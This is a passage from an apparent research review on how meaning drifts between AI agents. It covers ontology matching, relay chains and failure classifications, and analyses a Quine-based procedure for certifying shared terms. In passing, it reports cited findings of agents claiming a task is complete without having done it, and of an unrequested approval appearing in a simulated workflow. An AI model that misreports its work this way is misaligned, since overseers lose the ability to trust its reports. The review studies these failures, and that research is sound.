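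The low scores for broader concepts have several causes. Often the correct answer was not among the five candidates, so better reasoning could not have found it. Without the search through higher levels, AgentMap's score on anatomy fell from 35.4% to 14.8%. The scoring also accepted only the closest broader concept, so a correct but more general choice would count as wrong even though it would only make a message vaguer. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small model from 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

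False claims of equivalence are the errors that lead to silent drift, but Song and colleagues do not report how many there were. When they reran the same cases and told the program to look for a broader concept, its accuracy rose by only 2 to 10 points, so ruling out equivalence fixed few of the errors. False equivalences may still have been common, because the program could have replaced them with the wrong broader concept.

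Older results point to the same weakness. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a study in which Macilenti and colleagues (2024) applied a prompting method from the OAEI tests to a larger, unpublished alignment. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on pairs in which one concept was broader than the other. Macilenti and colleagues attributed this to the larger number of candidates and to such pairs. Another possible reason is that the models had seen some of the public answers in training, because the OAEI has used the Anatomy data since 2007.

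Sometimes the right translation of a concept is a combination of concepts. The billing database probably contains purchase dates, so it could express the sales agent's meaning exactly as "customers whose last purchase was within 12 months". The OAEI calls such combinations complex correspondences. In its main conference test of them in 2025, the only participant, Matcha, found no correct ones.

### Whether a matcher can tell that nothing corresponds

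On Anatomy, matchers were good at correctly leaving concepts unmatched. The answer key has about 1,500 pairs, so roughly 1,200 of the 2,744 mouse concepts have no equivalent in the human ontology. Agent-OM submitted only 57 wrong pairs, so it left nearly all of those concepts unmatched.

This caution depends partly on the software around the model. In the conference test, Agent-OM discarded every pair that scored below 0.9. But a high score does not always mean that a pair is correct. When Matcha compared two ontologies about recycling and bio-based products, every pair with its highest confidence score was wrong.

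AgentMap lets the model answer "none" when it looks for an equivalent concept, but two later rules favour a match. Once the model has proposed an equivalent, the next step must choose either that concept or one of its neighbours. And if another concept has the same name or synonym, AgentMap marks the two as equivalent even when the model has classified one as broader. On medical data, this second rule slightly improves the results. With the company's ontologies, it would mark the two kinds of "active customer" as equivalent even if the model had correctly distinguished them.

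One of the 2026 tests, which OAEI (2026) built from defence and security ontologies, includes "no counterpart" among the 50 options for each concept. The test can therefore directly measure how often a system picks a counterpart when it should pick none.

### From a test score to a message

A matching program can see both ontologies, including each concept's synonyms and neighbours, and someone checks its answers afterwards. The receiver of a message has neither advantage. The billing agent, for example, sees only one sentence from the sales agent and none of the sales agent's definitions. A sentence can contain clues, such as the word "renewal", which might suggest annual subscriptions, but neither the OAEI tests nor *AgentMap* measured how far such clues make up for the missing ontology.

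A matcher's error rate could therefore be lower or higher than the error rate for messages. It counts every concept once, while agents use some concepts constantly and others never. If 95% of a stored alignment is correct but "active customer" is among the other 5%, every renewal order will go wrong. A message may also depend on several terms. If it depends on five, each with an independent 95% chance of being mapped correctly, the chance that all five are correct is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. But some wrong mappings never matter, because the two definitions happen to cover the same customers or the message goes in the safe direction.

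Adding a check helps only if the checker is reliable enough for the task. In another OAEI test, matchers can ask a simulated user whether a pair is correct. On the conference data, the ALIN system scored 0.665 without help and 0.79 with a perfect user. With a user who was wrong 20% of the time, it scored 0.635, worse than with no user. When the user was wrong 10% of the time, only 56% of the "yes" answers were right, because most of the pairs ALIN asked about were incorrect.

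The balance would usually be different for messages. Suppose a receiver interprets 95% of messages correctly and a checker with a 10% error rate reviews them all. If their mistakes are independent, 99.4% of the checker's approvals will be right, but about two-thirds of its objections will be false alarms. But if the checker is a similar model that also assumes "active" means 30 days, it will approve the renewal order too.

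## What relay experiments and recorded failures show about chains of agents

An ontology matcher translates each concept once, but in an agent system, several agents may each rewrite a message before passing it on. Researchers have studied such chains by having language models play a version of telephone, the children's game in which players whisper a sentence along a line and compare the last version with the first.

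### The first relay experiments

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, took their design from research on how stories change as people retell them. They ran chains of 50 steps with 20 starting texts and six models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families. In the main experiment, every agent in a chain used the same model and received the same one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured each version's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

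The texts often moved towards a typical value, which the researchers call an attractor. To locate it, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of the chain, $x_{50}$, from its value at the start, $x_0$:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0.$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, each further chain brings the value closer to the attractor, $I/(1-s)$, and $1-s$ measures the strength of the attraction. For example, if $I$ is 400 characters and $s$ is 0.2 for length, the attractor is 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would have 600 after one chain and 520 after a second.

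Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than the instruction to rephrase. The direction of change also depended on the model, with GPT-3.5 shortening texts on average and GPT-4o-mini lengthening them. However, none of the four measures tests whether a text keeps its meaning, so all four could stay almost the same if "12 months" became "30 days" somewhere in the chain.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured factual accuracy after repeated translation. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translated short documents from English into another language and back, 100 times in a row. A judge model then split each result into individual statements and checked them against the original. This method catches false statements better than omissions, because a text reduced to one true sentence would still score perfectly.

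In one translation chain through Thai, the original article reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, the text described a bus being fined $50,000 after a rock fell off it. By the hundredth, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after an accident and an explosion.

Accuracy fell much more slowly through French than through Thai. On news articles, the average gradient of the score was −0.004 for French and −0.018 for Thai with Llama, and −0.007 and −0.038 with Mistral. These figures can be used to rank the languages, but they can't be the loss per round over the whole chain, since a score that starts at 1 and falls by 0.038 a round would be negative by round 27.

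Mixing models had no consistent effect. A chain that used both models did slightly worse through French than either model alone, but through Thai its result fell between theirs. A stricter prompt helped preserve more facts. Setting the temperature near zero, which makes a model's choice of words almost deterministic, also helped. At that setting, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

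### Newer models and different instructions

Newer models can lose most of a text or almost none of it when they relay it. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations along a chain of 100 agents running Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

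By contrast, Zeng (*Faithful, Not Corrective*, 2026) had agents pass on twelve facts from a work handover, such as a task's owner and a deadline. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every format tested. When the prompt told the agents to write in English, convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes exactly, all the facts survived. Giving the agents analysis to do at each hop changed the result by less than two percentage points.

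The chains differed in length and model, but the instructions probably explain much of the gap. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents had to share "the important parts", which encourages them to leave things out, while Zeng's had to reissue the complete handover. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tested the effect of an instruction directly by repeating an earlier 15-agent experiment without the instruction to pass on a message "as accurately as possible", and the high accuracy disappeared.

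Agents in working systems must often summarise or transform what they receive, so in this respect they are closer to Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. Zeng cites a study of delegated work in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such drops occur only with a weak model or with stages that transform the content.

Some kinds of detail disappear faster than others. In the library article, the city's name survived in every chain, whereas hedges, quotations, percentages and durations had half-lives of one to three hops. If a sales agent writes "customers who bought within the last 12 months", later agents may drop the 12 months, because it is a duration. The article contained only one duration, so the evidence about durations is thin.

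Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 hops, all ten expressed much the same moderate confidence, so an agent at the end of such a chain could no longer tell a guess from an established fact.

*EAIR* (2026) found the same loss of hedges in simulated business workflows. Of 146 summaries written at the first handoff, 137 left out the manager's uncertainty. A remark such as "this is probably fine" would arrive as "this is fine". Scope changed far less often, in at most 3.3% of cases at any hop. In one recorded run, an approval nobody had given emerged over five hops.

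Of 150 runs, 96 showed signs of drift, but in 60 of these the agents caught it before anything reached the customer. When the researchers removed time pressure, drifted messages reached the customer in 5 of 30 runs instead of 9, though the agents also left far more messages unsent. A merge rule that *EAIR* calls weak achieved the same reduction without lowering the number of messages sent.

Chains of agents also seem to work better when each agent can consult the original material instead of only a running summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on knowledge that the agents first had to work out for themselves. Every model lost some of it at handoff, and most of the loss came from summarising an earlier summary instead of the evidence. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports that errors spread less in chains that preserved more of the intermediate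 information.

### When every hop keeps the same share

A simple model of a chain assumes that each hop keeps a fraction $p$ of the facts. After $n$ hops, the share that remains is

$$R_n = p^n.$$

If each fact survives a hop with probability $p = 0.98$, ten hops leave $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, of the facts. With $p = 0.95$, they leave 60%. A test of a single handoff might easily miss the three-point difference per hop, which grows to 22 points after ten hops. The model is a useful warning, but it assumes that all facts are equally fragile, every hop is equally risky and no agent restores lost facts.

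Those assumptions failed when Zeng tested a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the share of facts still in the message word for word. The last column gives the simple model's prediction if every hop were like the first.

| Format | After hop 1 | After hop 6 | Predicted after hop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English with an instruction to be precise | 94.7% | 81.5% | 72% |
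| Free English prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 44% |
| JSON with fixed fields | 84.2% | 80.0% | 36% |
| Subject–predicate–object lines | 83.0% | 64.5% | 33% |
| Key–value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 15% |

The prediction is too pessimistic for every format because the first hop was the hardest. The weak model had to convert a prose brief into the required format, and after that it mostly had to copy. This is clearest with JSON, which lost 16% of the facts at the first hop and then only about 1% of the remainder at each later one. A developer who measured only one handoff would have rejected JSON, although by the end of the chain it had kept almost as many facts as the best format.

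Losses also slow down over successive hops when some details survive better than others. Suppose half the details in a message have a 50% chance of surviving each hop and the other half always survive. After ten hops, just over 50% of the details would remain on average, because nearly all the fragile ones would be gone and the durable ones would be intact. The simple model would predict about 6%, because it applies the first hop's average survival rate of 75% to every hop.

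Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains behaved much like this. About two-thirds of the details disappeared in the first 20 hops, which corresponds to a $p$ of roughly 0.95. At that rate, an average of 0.1 details out of 26 would have remained after 100 hops, but the actual average was 8.8. The text had settled into a short form that the model could pass on with little further change. Such a text need not be accurate. Mohamed and colleagues' most complex translation chains passed through four other languages in each round, and their accuracy score was 0.054 after ten rounds and still 0.04 after 100.

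Errors can also come in clusters. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields and found that even frontier models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content, through rare but severe errors. An average like this doesn't show the risk to any one message. If every hop loses 5% of the facts in every message, each message keeps about 60% of its facts after ten hops. If instead every hop has a 5% chance of ruining the whole message, about 60% of messages arrive intact and 40% are useless. The average loss is the same in both cases, but they call for different checks.

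Later agents may repair some of the damage. If each hop restores a fraction $r$ of what is missing, the model becomes

$$R_{n+1} = pR_n + r(1-R_n),$$

and the share that remains levels off at $r/(1-p+r)$. With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.2$, this is 80%, however long the chain becomes. But an agent can restore only what it can infer or look up. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third hop, and the wrong name was still there after the sixth in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message revealed the right name. The agents in *EAIR* had more to go on, because in 89.3% of runs some part of the record still showed that the approval was missing or that nobody had requested it.

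### Relays with only one ontology

Most relay experiments don't give the agents different ontologies. Perez and colleagues used the same model and instruction throughout each main chain, as did Ghafouri and Ferrara. Mohamed and colleagues mixed models in some chains, but gave no model a database or working definition that conflicted with another's. These experiments therefore measure rewording and loss far better than they measure mismatched concepts.

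The renewal order shows that a relay test of exact wording can miss a misunderstanding. If six agents pass on "Send the renewal offer to all active customers" word for word, they get a perfect score, but the billing agent at the end still applies its 30-day definition of "active", and 3,100 customers miss the offer. If one agent rewrites the order as "everyone who bought from us in the past year", the change counts as a loss, although this version is much more likely to produce the right mailing.

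The retention rate of a relay is thus neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much meaning survives between agents with different ontologies. But the two problems interact, because a definition written into the message can prevent a mismatch only if it reaches the receiver, and the relay results suggest that agents told to summarise will drop qualifications early. To separate the effects, an experiment would need chains of agents with known, conflicting definitions, and a score based on the cases the last agent selects. Each hop would then include the errors that a single mapping can introduce.

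In studies of delegation, accuracy may also fall for reasons unrelated to communication. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared a single agent that could search for answers with an orchestrator that could pass the question to other agents. When delegation was optional, the orchestrator did worse in 22 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and time period, and better in seven. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% to 43% on questions about GDP figures published after its training data ended. But when it had the choice, the orchestrator answered 21% of all questions from memory, so no message could have been misread in those cases. Forcing GPT-5 to delegate reduced its accuracy on the GDP questions further, to 35%, so answering from memory doesn't fully explain the drop.

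### What went wrong in recorded runs

Researchers can also start from failures in complete agent systems and work backwards. The best-known attempt is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a classification of failures called MAST. Its data set has 1,642 traces, or records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven agent frameworks. Human experts developed 14 types of failure from a sample of traces and tested how consistently they applied them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A language model that labelled traces in the same way had a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

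About 32% of the failures fell under "inter-agent misalignment". That sounds like a measure of how often agents misunderstand one another, but the category is much broader:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures | Could it be a difference of meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's actions do not match its own reasoning | 13.2% | Rarely, since one agent can do this alone |
| An agent does not ask for clarification | 6.8% | Often, but the information may simply be missing |
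| Other types, including withheld or ignored information | About 12% | Sometimes |

The failure closest to meaning drift is not asking for clarification. This would include the billing agent, which could have asked what "active" meant, but also an agent that never requested a password it needed, a failure unrelated to definitions. If differences of meaning caused every failure in the category except the mismatch between reasoning and action, the total would be about 19%. The true share within this category is presumably much lower, but the labels are not detailed enough for a better estimate.

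Meaning drift could also be behind some failures in MAST's other categories. If an agent violates its specification because it understood a word differently from the person who wrote it, the trace may show only the violation. MAST's labels also depend on somebody noticing a problem, so silent drift is the kind of failure that such a collection is most likely to miss. The renewal run ended with a completed task, 900 correctly sent offers and no complaint. An annotator without access to the sales agent's definition would have had little reason to mark it as a failure.

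Later researchers have interpreted the MAST categories in different ways. *ToMAS* (2026) describes inter-agent misalignment as a failure to track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) groups violated specifications, inconsistencies and mismatches between reasoning and action under "semantic drift". A percentage for that group would mostly count failures other than two agents giving a message different meanings.

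Newer classifications separate some of these problems. *AgentRx* (2026) assigns one label to the step that caused a run to fail, and one of its labels covers an agent misinterpreting the output of a tool, whether its own or another agent's. This label is narrower and more useful than "misalignment", but using only one label forces a choice when a failure has several causes. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts failures into four stages and found signs of at least two in most failed runs. Its four human annotators showed moderate to substantial agreement, with kappas from 0.40 to 0.69, so the boundaries between stages are not always clear even to experts.

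Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed debates. In these debates, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Each debate could receive more than one label. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates and had problems reaching a consensus in 83.4%. In 62.1%, they kept a wrong framing of the question even after a correction.

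Pitre and colleagues also checked 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them, so the figures above don't mean that misunderstandings are rare or harmless. The main difference between successful and failed debates was whether the agents recovered from their errors. A persistent wrong framing appeared in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of comparable failed ones. Mismatched interpretations and misread questions were among the easier errors to correct.

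That last finding is encouraging, but it depends on all the agents in a debate answering the same question, so that a misreading tends to produce a different answer that the others can see and challenge. Only the billing agent answered the renewal order, so there was no other mailing list to compare with its 900 names, and its report contained no sign of disagreement. Most of the debating models were also older or fairly small, so the error rates may not apply to current systems.

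Better evidence helped the debates more than a different team structure did. Giving agents access to relevant documents reduced the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team size from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and larger teams were more likely to suppress a correct minority answer.

### Whether natural language is the bottleneck

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue instead that such failures stem from natural language itself. A language model represents information internally as long lists of numbers, which it compresses into a short string of words when it writes a sentence. In their notation, agent A has an internal state $h_A$ and sends the message $l = f(h_A)$. Because $f$ maps many states to the same words, agent B cannot recover $h_A$ with certainty. Its reconstruction,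 $\hat{h}_B$, will almost always differ from $h_A$, and the researchers conclude that these differences accumulate as the agents continue to talk.

The argument fits the renewal order rather well, because "active customers" could be read using either agent's definition. Zhou and colleagues are also right that fluent conversation can hide a failure to coordinate.

But losing information is harmful only if the receiver needs it. The billing agent only had to select the same 4,000 customers, not reproduce the sales agent's entire internal state. English could have expressed the 12-month condition, but the sales agent left it out.

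The mathematics does not establish that errors get worse, either. Zhou and colleagues define the total loss as a sum of squared differences over all the steps:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2\right].$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so the total can never fall, even if the agents understand each other better at every step. If the difference were 4 at the first step, 1 at the second and 0 from then on, the total would stay at 5 even though communication had become perfect. The formula also assumes that the two states are comparable. Two different models may use lists of numbers that differ in length and whose positions have no common meaning. Somebody would first have to work out how one model's numbers correspond to the other's, which is close to the problem of relating two ontologies.

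Zhou and colleagues support the claim with other researchers' findings rather than an experiment of their own. They cite Cemri and colleagues on agents that report a task as complete without having done it. This is a serious fault, but a single agent can commit it, and changing the language between agents would not necessarily make the report true. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also assumes the loss between an agent's internal state and its text. It makes a related observation that is easier to defend, that standard agent designs have no built-in check of whether the receiver understood the sender. That is a missing check rather than a defect in language.

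Zeng's relay is the most direct evidence against a strong version of the claim. Ordinary English with an instruction to be precise carried all twelve facts through six hops, and free prose did about as well as JSON. With the weak model, the format mattered a great deal, but precise English still scored highest at the end. Model quality and the instruction seem to have mattered more than whether the message was in sentences. However, the facts were simple and easy to put into words, so the relay provides little evidence about information that a model can use but can't easily express, which is where Zhou and colleagues' argument is strongest.

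They also overstate what the older agent languages did by describing KQML and ACL as ensuring semantically consistent messages. KQML left the content opaque, and a FIPA agent could misinterpret a familiar word without breaking any rule.

Zhou and colleagues propose that agents instead exchange structured numerical representations of their states and plans. Such a message might have carried the sales agent's 12-month condition even though the agent did not mention it. Testing this would require keeping the agents and the task the same and changing only the channel. Zeng's comparison comes close to this design, but all five of its formats are text. Other researchers have built channels that pass one model's internal values directly to another. As Zeng points out, these channels require access to both models' internals, which a company doesn't have when it connects its agent to one running on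 another company's model.

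## Testing whether two agents mean the same by a word

A company's engineers can rarely inspect another company's model, but they can ask its agent questions and record the answers. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (February 2026), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues at Microsoft AI and Wabash College, describes a test based on this idea. Two agents judge the same cases, and they may use a word in important decisions only if they seldom contradict each other about it.

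In their example, a policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". The policy agent counts any concern as high-risk, but the execution agent counts only severe ones. The execution agent then misses cases that the policy agent would count as high-risk, while both operate as if they were enforcing the same policy. If the interpretations were reversed, the execution agent would flag too many routine cases. Either way, the mismatch goes unnoticed until it causes a breach.

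### Agents built on the same model

Even agents that run on the same model may need such a test. Schoenegger and colleagues expect fine-tuning, different prompts and separate updates to make copies of a model diverge, and research on content moderation supports them. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned older language models to detect toxic text, varying only the random seed used in training. For about 30% of the texts, the verdict could change with the seed. Any two of the models would disagree on fewer texts, but some of the disagreements were over texts on which human annotators were unanimous.

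A prompt can have a similar effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave the same model different political personas and compared how they labelled hateful content. Of the texts that at least two personas labelled differently, groups of personas agreed on roughly 78% to 90%. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports substantial disagreement when Qwen2.5-7B took on 16 personality types.

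In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) found systematic differences in what models from different companies classify as harmful. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation system treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group it targets, while others seemed to go by the overall sentiment. These models are now old, and current ones may differ less. A test can detect a systematic difference like this one, provided it includes a sentence with both a slur and a compliment.

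### Quine's stimulus meaning

The idea behind the test comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. The linguist hears "Gavagai" when a rabbit appears, then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Quine defines the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence as the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent, paired with the set that would prompt dissent. A stimulus meaning applies to one speaker at one date. If the same stimulation later gets the opposite answer, the sentence's stimulus meaning for that speaker has changed.

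Schoenegger and colleagues replace the stimulations with events, such as posts, images or transactions. Each event has a public identifier, so other people can look up what the agents judged. An agent answers "assent", "dissent" or "neutral" when asked whether a term applies to an event, and its answers make up the term's stimulus meaning for that agent. In effect, these answers give the term's extension, with a separate group for cases the agent won't decide.

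Quine's linguist accepts a "significant approximation" between two speakers rather than an exact match, and the test sets a numerical threshold for how close they must be. Quine also thought the method suited some words much better than others. People who look at the same object will nearly always agree on whether it is red. But their answer to whether a man is a bachelor depends on what they know about him, so two speakers may answer differently even if they understand the word in the same way.

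"Active customer" is more like "bachelor" than "red" because applying it depends on background information. If the event shows only a customer's name, each agent will consult its own records, and an invoice missing from one agent's records will look like a difference of meaning. Quine notes that "bachelor" behaves more like "red" if the stimulation is long enough to include learning about the man. The company could similarly include the date of each customer's last purchase in the event.

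### How a term gets certified

The procedure for one term and two agents is as follows:

1. Somebody draws a sample of events and asks both agents whether the term applies to each.
2. A public ledger, which nobody can alter afterwards, records every verdict.
3. A program counts $k$, the events on which neither agent was neutral, and $c$, the events among those on which one agent assented and the other dissented.
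4. It calculates an upper bound $u$ on the true contradiction rate, since a small sample may contain unusually few contradictions.
5. It certifies the term if $u$ is no higher than a threshold $\tau$ and the agents' coverage is high enough. Coverage is $k$ divided by the number of events on which at least one agent took a side.

The certified terms form a core vocabulary. The agents may use only these terms for decisions that require agreement, a rule that Schoenegger and colleagues call core-guarded reasoning. The agents can still use other terms for exploration and low-stakes messages.

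The upper bound comes from the Wilson formula for estimating a proportion:

$$u = \frac{c + z^2/2 + z\sqrt{c(k-c)/k + z^2/4}}{k + z^2}$$

The value of $z$ depends on the required confidence. For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.645 and $z^2$ is about 2.706. If the agents never contradict each other, $c$ is zero and the formula reduces to

$$u = \frac{z^2}{k+z^2}.$$

With 51 comparable events, $u$ is 5.04%, just above a 5% threshold. With 52 it is 4.95%, so the term passes. If there is one contradiction, the term needs 87 events, which give a bound of 4.99%. The last column of the table shows how many events an exact binomial calculation requires.

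| Contradictions | Events needed, Wilson | Events needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |

This is little testing for catching an error like the one in the renewal order. The sales and billing agents disagree about 31% of the company's customers, so if the company tested the agents on 52 customers chosen at random, the chance of seeing no contradiction would be about four in a billion. Stricter thresholds require more events: at 2%, the bottom of the range suggested for safety-critical uses, a term needs 133 events without a contradiction.

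### Simulated agents

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the procedure on two simulated agents with six colour words, the kind of vocabulary for which Quine thought stimulus meaning worked best. Each run used 400 events for the audit and 600 to measure disagreement afterwards. The threshold was 5%, the confidence 95% and the minimum coverage 10%. The researchers added noise by making 5% of verdicts neutral and reversing 1% of the rest, so even two identical agents would contradict each other on about 2% of events.

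| Condition | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Average terms certified, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents with noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate drift: one agent differs on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| High divergence: random definitions | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Under moderate drift, the procedure reduced disagreement to the noise level but left the agents with fewer than half of their words. Under high divergence, it certified no terms in 95 of 100 runs, so disagreement fell from 40.7% to 1.8% mostly because the agents had no terms left to use. The remaining 1.8% presumably comes from the other five runs. An average of 0.2 certified terms over all 100 runs implies three to five in each of those five, so the random definitions in those runs were probably nearly alike.

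When agents have random definitions, the correct result is to certify nothing. A developer would want to know this before connecting them, but it doesn't help the agents communicate.

The identical agents also lost more than two of their six words on average because the samples were small, even though they meant the same by all six. If noise makes two agents contradict each other 2% of the time, they have only a 35% chance of avoiding a contradiction over 52 events. A term without a certificate may therefore be safe, and more events would often show this.

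### When a meaning changes after the audit

A certificate can go out of date when a developer updates an agent or the events change. Schoenegger and colleagues simulated this over 50 periods and changed one agent's use of a term in period 10. When they did not update the list of certified terms, disagreement on those terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%.

If the rate for the other terms stayed near 2% and the agents used all the terms equally often, they must have contradicted each other on about one in seven events for the changed term. A developer who monitored only the average, which is still below 5%, might have seen no reason to act.

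*Recertification* repeats the audit at intervals with fresh events and withdraws the certificate from any term that fails. In the simulation, it brought disagreement back to about 2%, while the average number of certified terms fell from 4.4 to 3.5. The agents continue to use a changed term until the next audit, so the length of the interval matters.

*Renegotiation* is a way to recover the lost words. The agent that has given more non-neutral verdicts on a term counts as more "entrenched", and the other agent adopts its interpretation. The term then has to pass a new audit. This raised the average to 4.0 certified terms. Schoenegger and colleagues describe the mechanism as a sketch, and entrenchment is a questionable way to choose a meaning. If the billing agent had classified more customers than the sales agent, both would adopt its 30-day definition. They would then pass the audit, but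 3,100 people would still miss the renewal offer.

Adopting an interpretation is easy to simulate, but real agents may not do it just by talking. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared people and language-model agents in games where partners had to describe things to each other. The people developed wording with their partners, and a turn was much more likely to contain a phrase the pair shared if the two had played together than if the researchers had paired them from different games. For the agents, about 98% of turns contained a shared phrase in both cases, apparently because of common training and wordy descriptions. The agents may have had little reason to settle on short names, since the task did not penalize wordiness. Still, a developer who wants one agent to adopt another's definition would be safer putting it in the prompt.

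### Two fine-tuned moderators

To test real language models, Schoenegger and colleagues made two content moderators from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained a separate set of additional weights for each moderator on 150 examples, with different proportions of labels so that the two would apply them differently. The vocabulary had six terms: "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". The researchers wrote 300 scenarios, set aside 120 for the audit, with a threshold of 6%, and then measured disagreement on 50 of the remaining 180.

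Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, with contradiction rates of 0% and 2%. Disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with these two.

This percentage is based on little data. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% means one or two contradictions, and one more would have changed the result considerably. The term "sensitive" also passed certification only narrowly. If the audit used the same 95% confidence level as the simulations, the agents must have contradicted each other twice, and a third contradiction would have made the term fail.

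Some reduction was also to be expected, because the procedure kept the terms on which the agents had disagreed least. For moderation, it matters more that the agents could no longer rely on "harmful" or "escalate", although they could still say that a post was not benign. The study measured how often the agents' verdicts conflicted but not how well one agent acted on the other's messages, so it doesn't show whether the two remaining words were enough for moderation.

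### How firm the guarantee is

Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that if a term passes, its true contradiction rate is at or below the threshold with at least the chosen confidence. This is slightly too strong, because the Wilson bound is approximate. In an example from *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) with samples of 20, 95% Wilson intervals contained the true value 95.3% of the time on average, but the figure can be lower for particular values. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) reports larger deviations near 1 and near 0, where the contradiction rates of useful terms lie.

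If a term's true contradiction rate is exactly 5%, its chance of passing 52 events without a contradiction is $0.95^{52}$, or 6.9% rather than the stated 5%. The exact method of Clopper and Pearson guarantees its stated confidence, as *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) explains. It would take only seven more events, so there is little reason not to use it.

A larger problem is that the confidence level limits how often a bad term passes, not what share of the passing terms are bad. Suppose two agents have 100 terms, of which 90 have a contradiction rate of 6% and ten have a rate of 1%. After 52 events each, about four of the bad terms and six of the good ones would pass. Even though the test had worked as designed, roughly 40% of the terms that passed would have contradiction rates above the threshold.

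The guarantee also covers only events like those in the sample. If the company drew its audit events from last month's invoices, every customer in the sample would be active under both definitions. The sales and billing agents would agree on all 52, but the first order to the whole customer base would go wrong. Even a valid certificate at 5% would allow them to differ on up to 500 of 10,000 customers.

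Agents may also disagree on what combinations of certified terms mean. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk".

### Rare cases and neutral answers

A low contradiction rate is weak evidence that two agents mean the same by a term that rarely applies. Suppose each agent calls 1% of events high-risk, but never the same ones. They contradict each other on only 2% of events, because they agree that the other 98% are not high-risk. In a sample of 150 events, the expected three contradictions would be few enough for the term to be certified.

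Such proportions are realistic. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.7% of prompt-response pairs were harmful (1,535 of 41,944). Two people and a language model all agreed on the label for 90% of a sample, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.72. An auditor could avoid the problem by including many cases that at least one agent considers high-risk and reporting the contradiction rate for those cases separately.

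Neutral answers leave another gap in the test because they never count as contradictions. Suppose the policy agent considers 520 audit cases high-risk. The execution agent agrees about the 52 most severe and answers "neutral" on the other 468. The term passes, with no contradictions and exactly 10% coverage, the minimum in the simulations. In practice, the execution agent would probably leave those 468 cases unflagged. A much higher minimum coverage would prevent this.

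### The same verdicts for different reasons

Two agents can agree on every case in an audit and still follow different rules. In Quine's example, a novice and an expert both know that the American coins called Indian nickels have a buffalo on the back, and they would classify every genuine coin alike. If they saw a coin with the usual front but a different back, the novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while the expert would call it a fake.

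Language models can also match the expected labels without applying the rule in their instructions. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on real conversations between users and chatbots. The models reached 90% to 94% accuracy on the data set's general label for unsafe content. The researchers then asked the models to judge separately whether the author intended harm and whether the text contained usable instructions for causing harm. When the two questions had opposite answers, the models got both right only 6% to 17% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, judged a question about how to get away with murder unsafe on both counts, although it contains no instructions.

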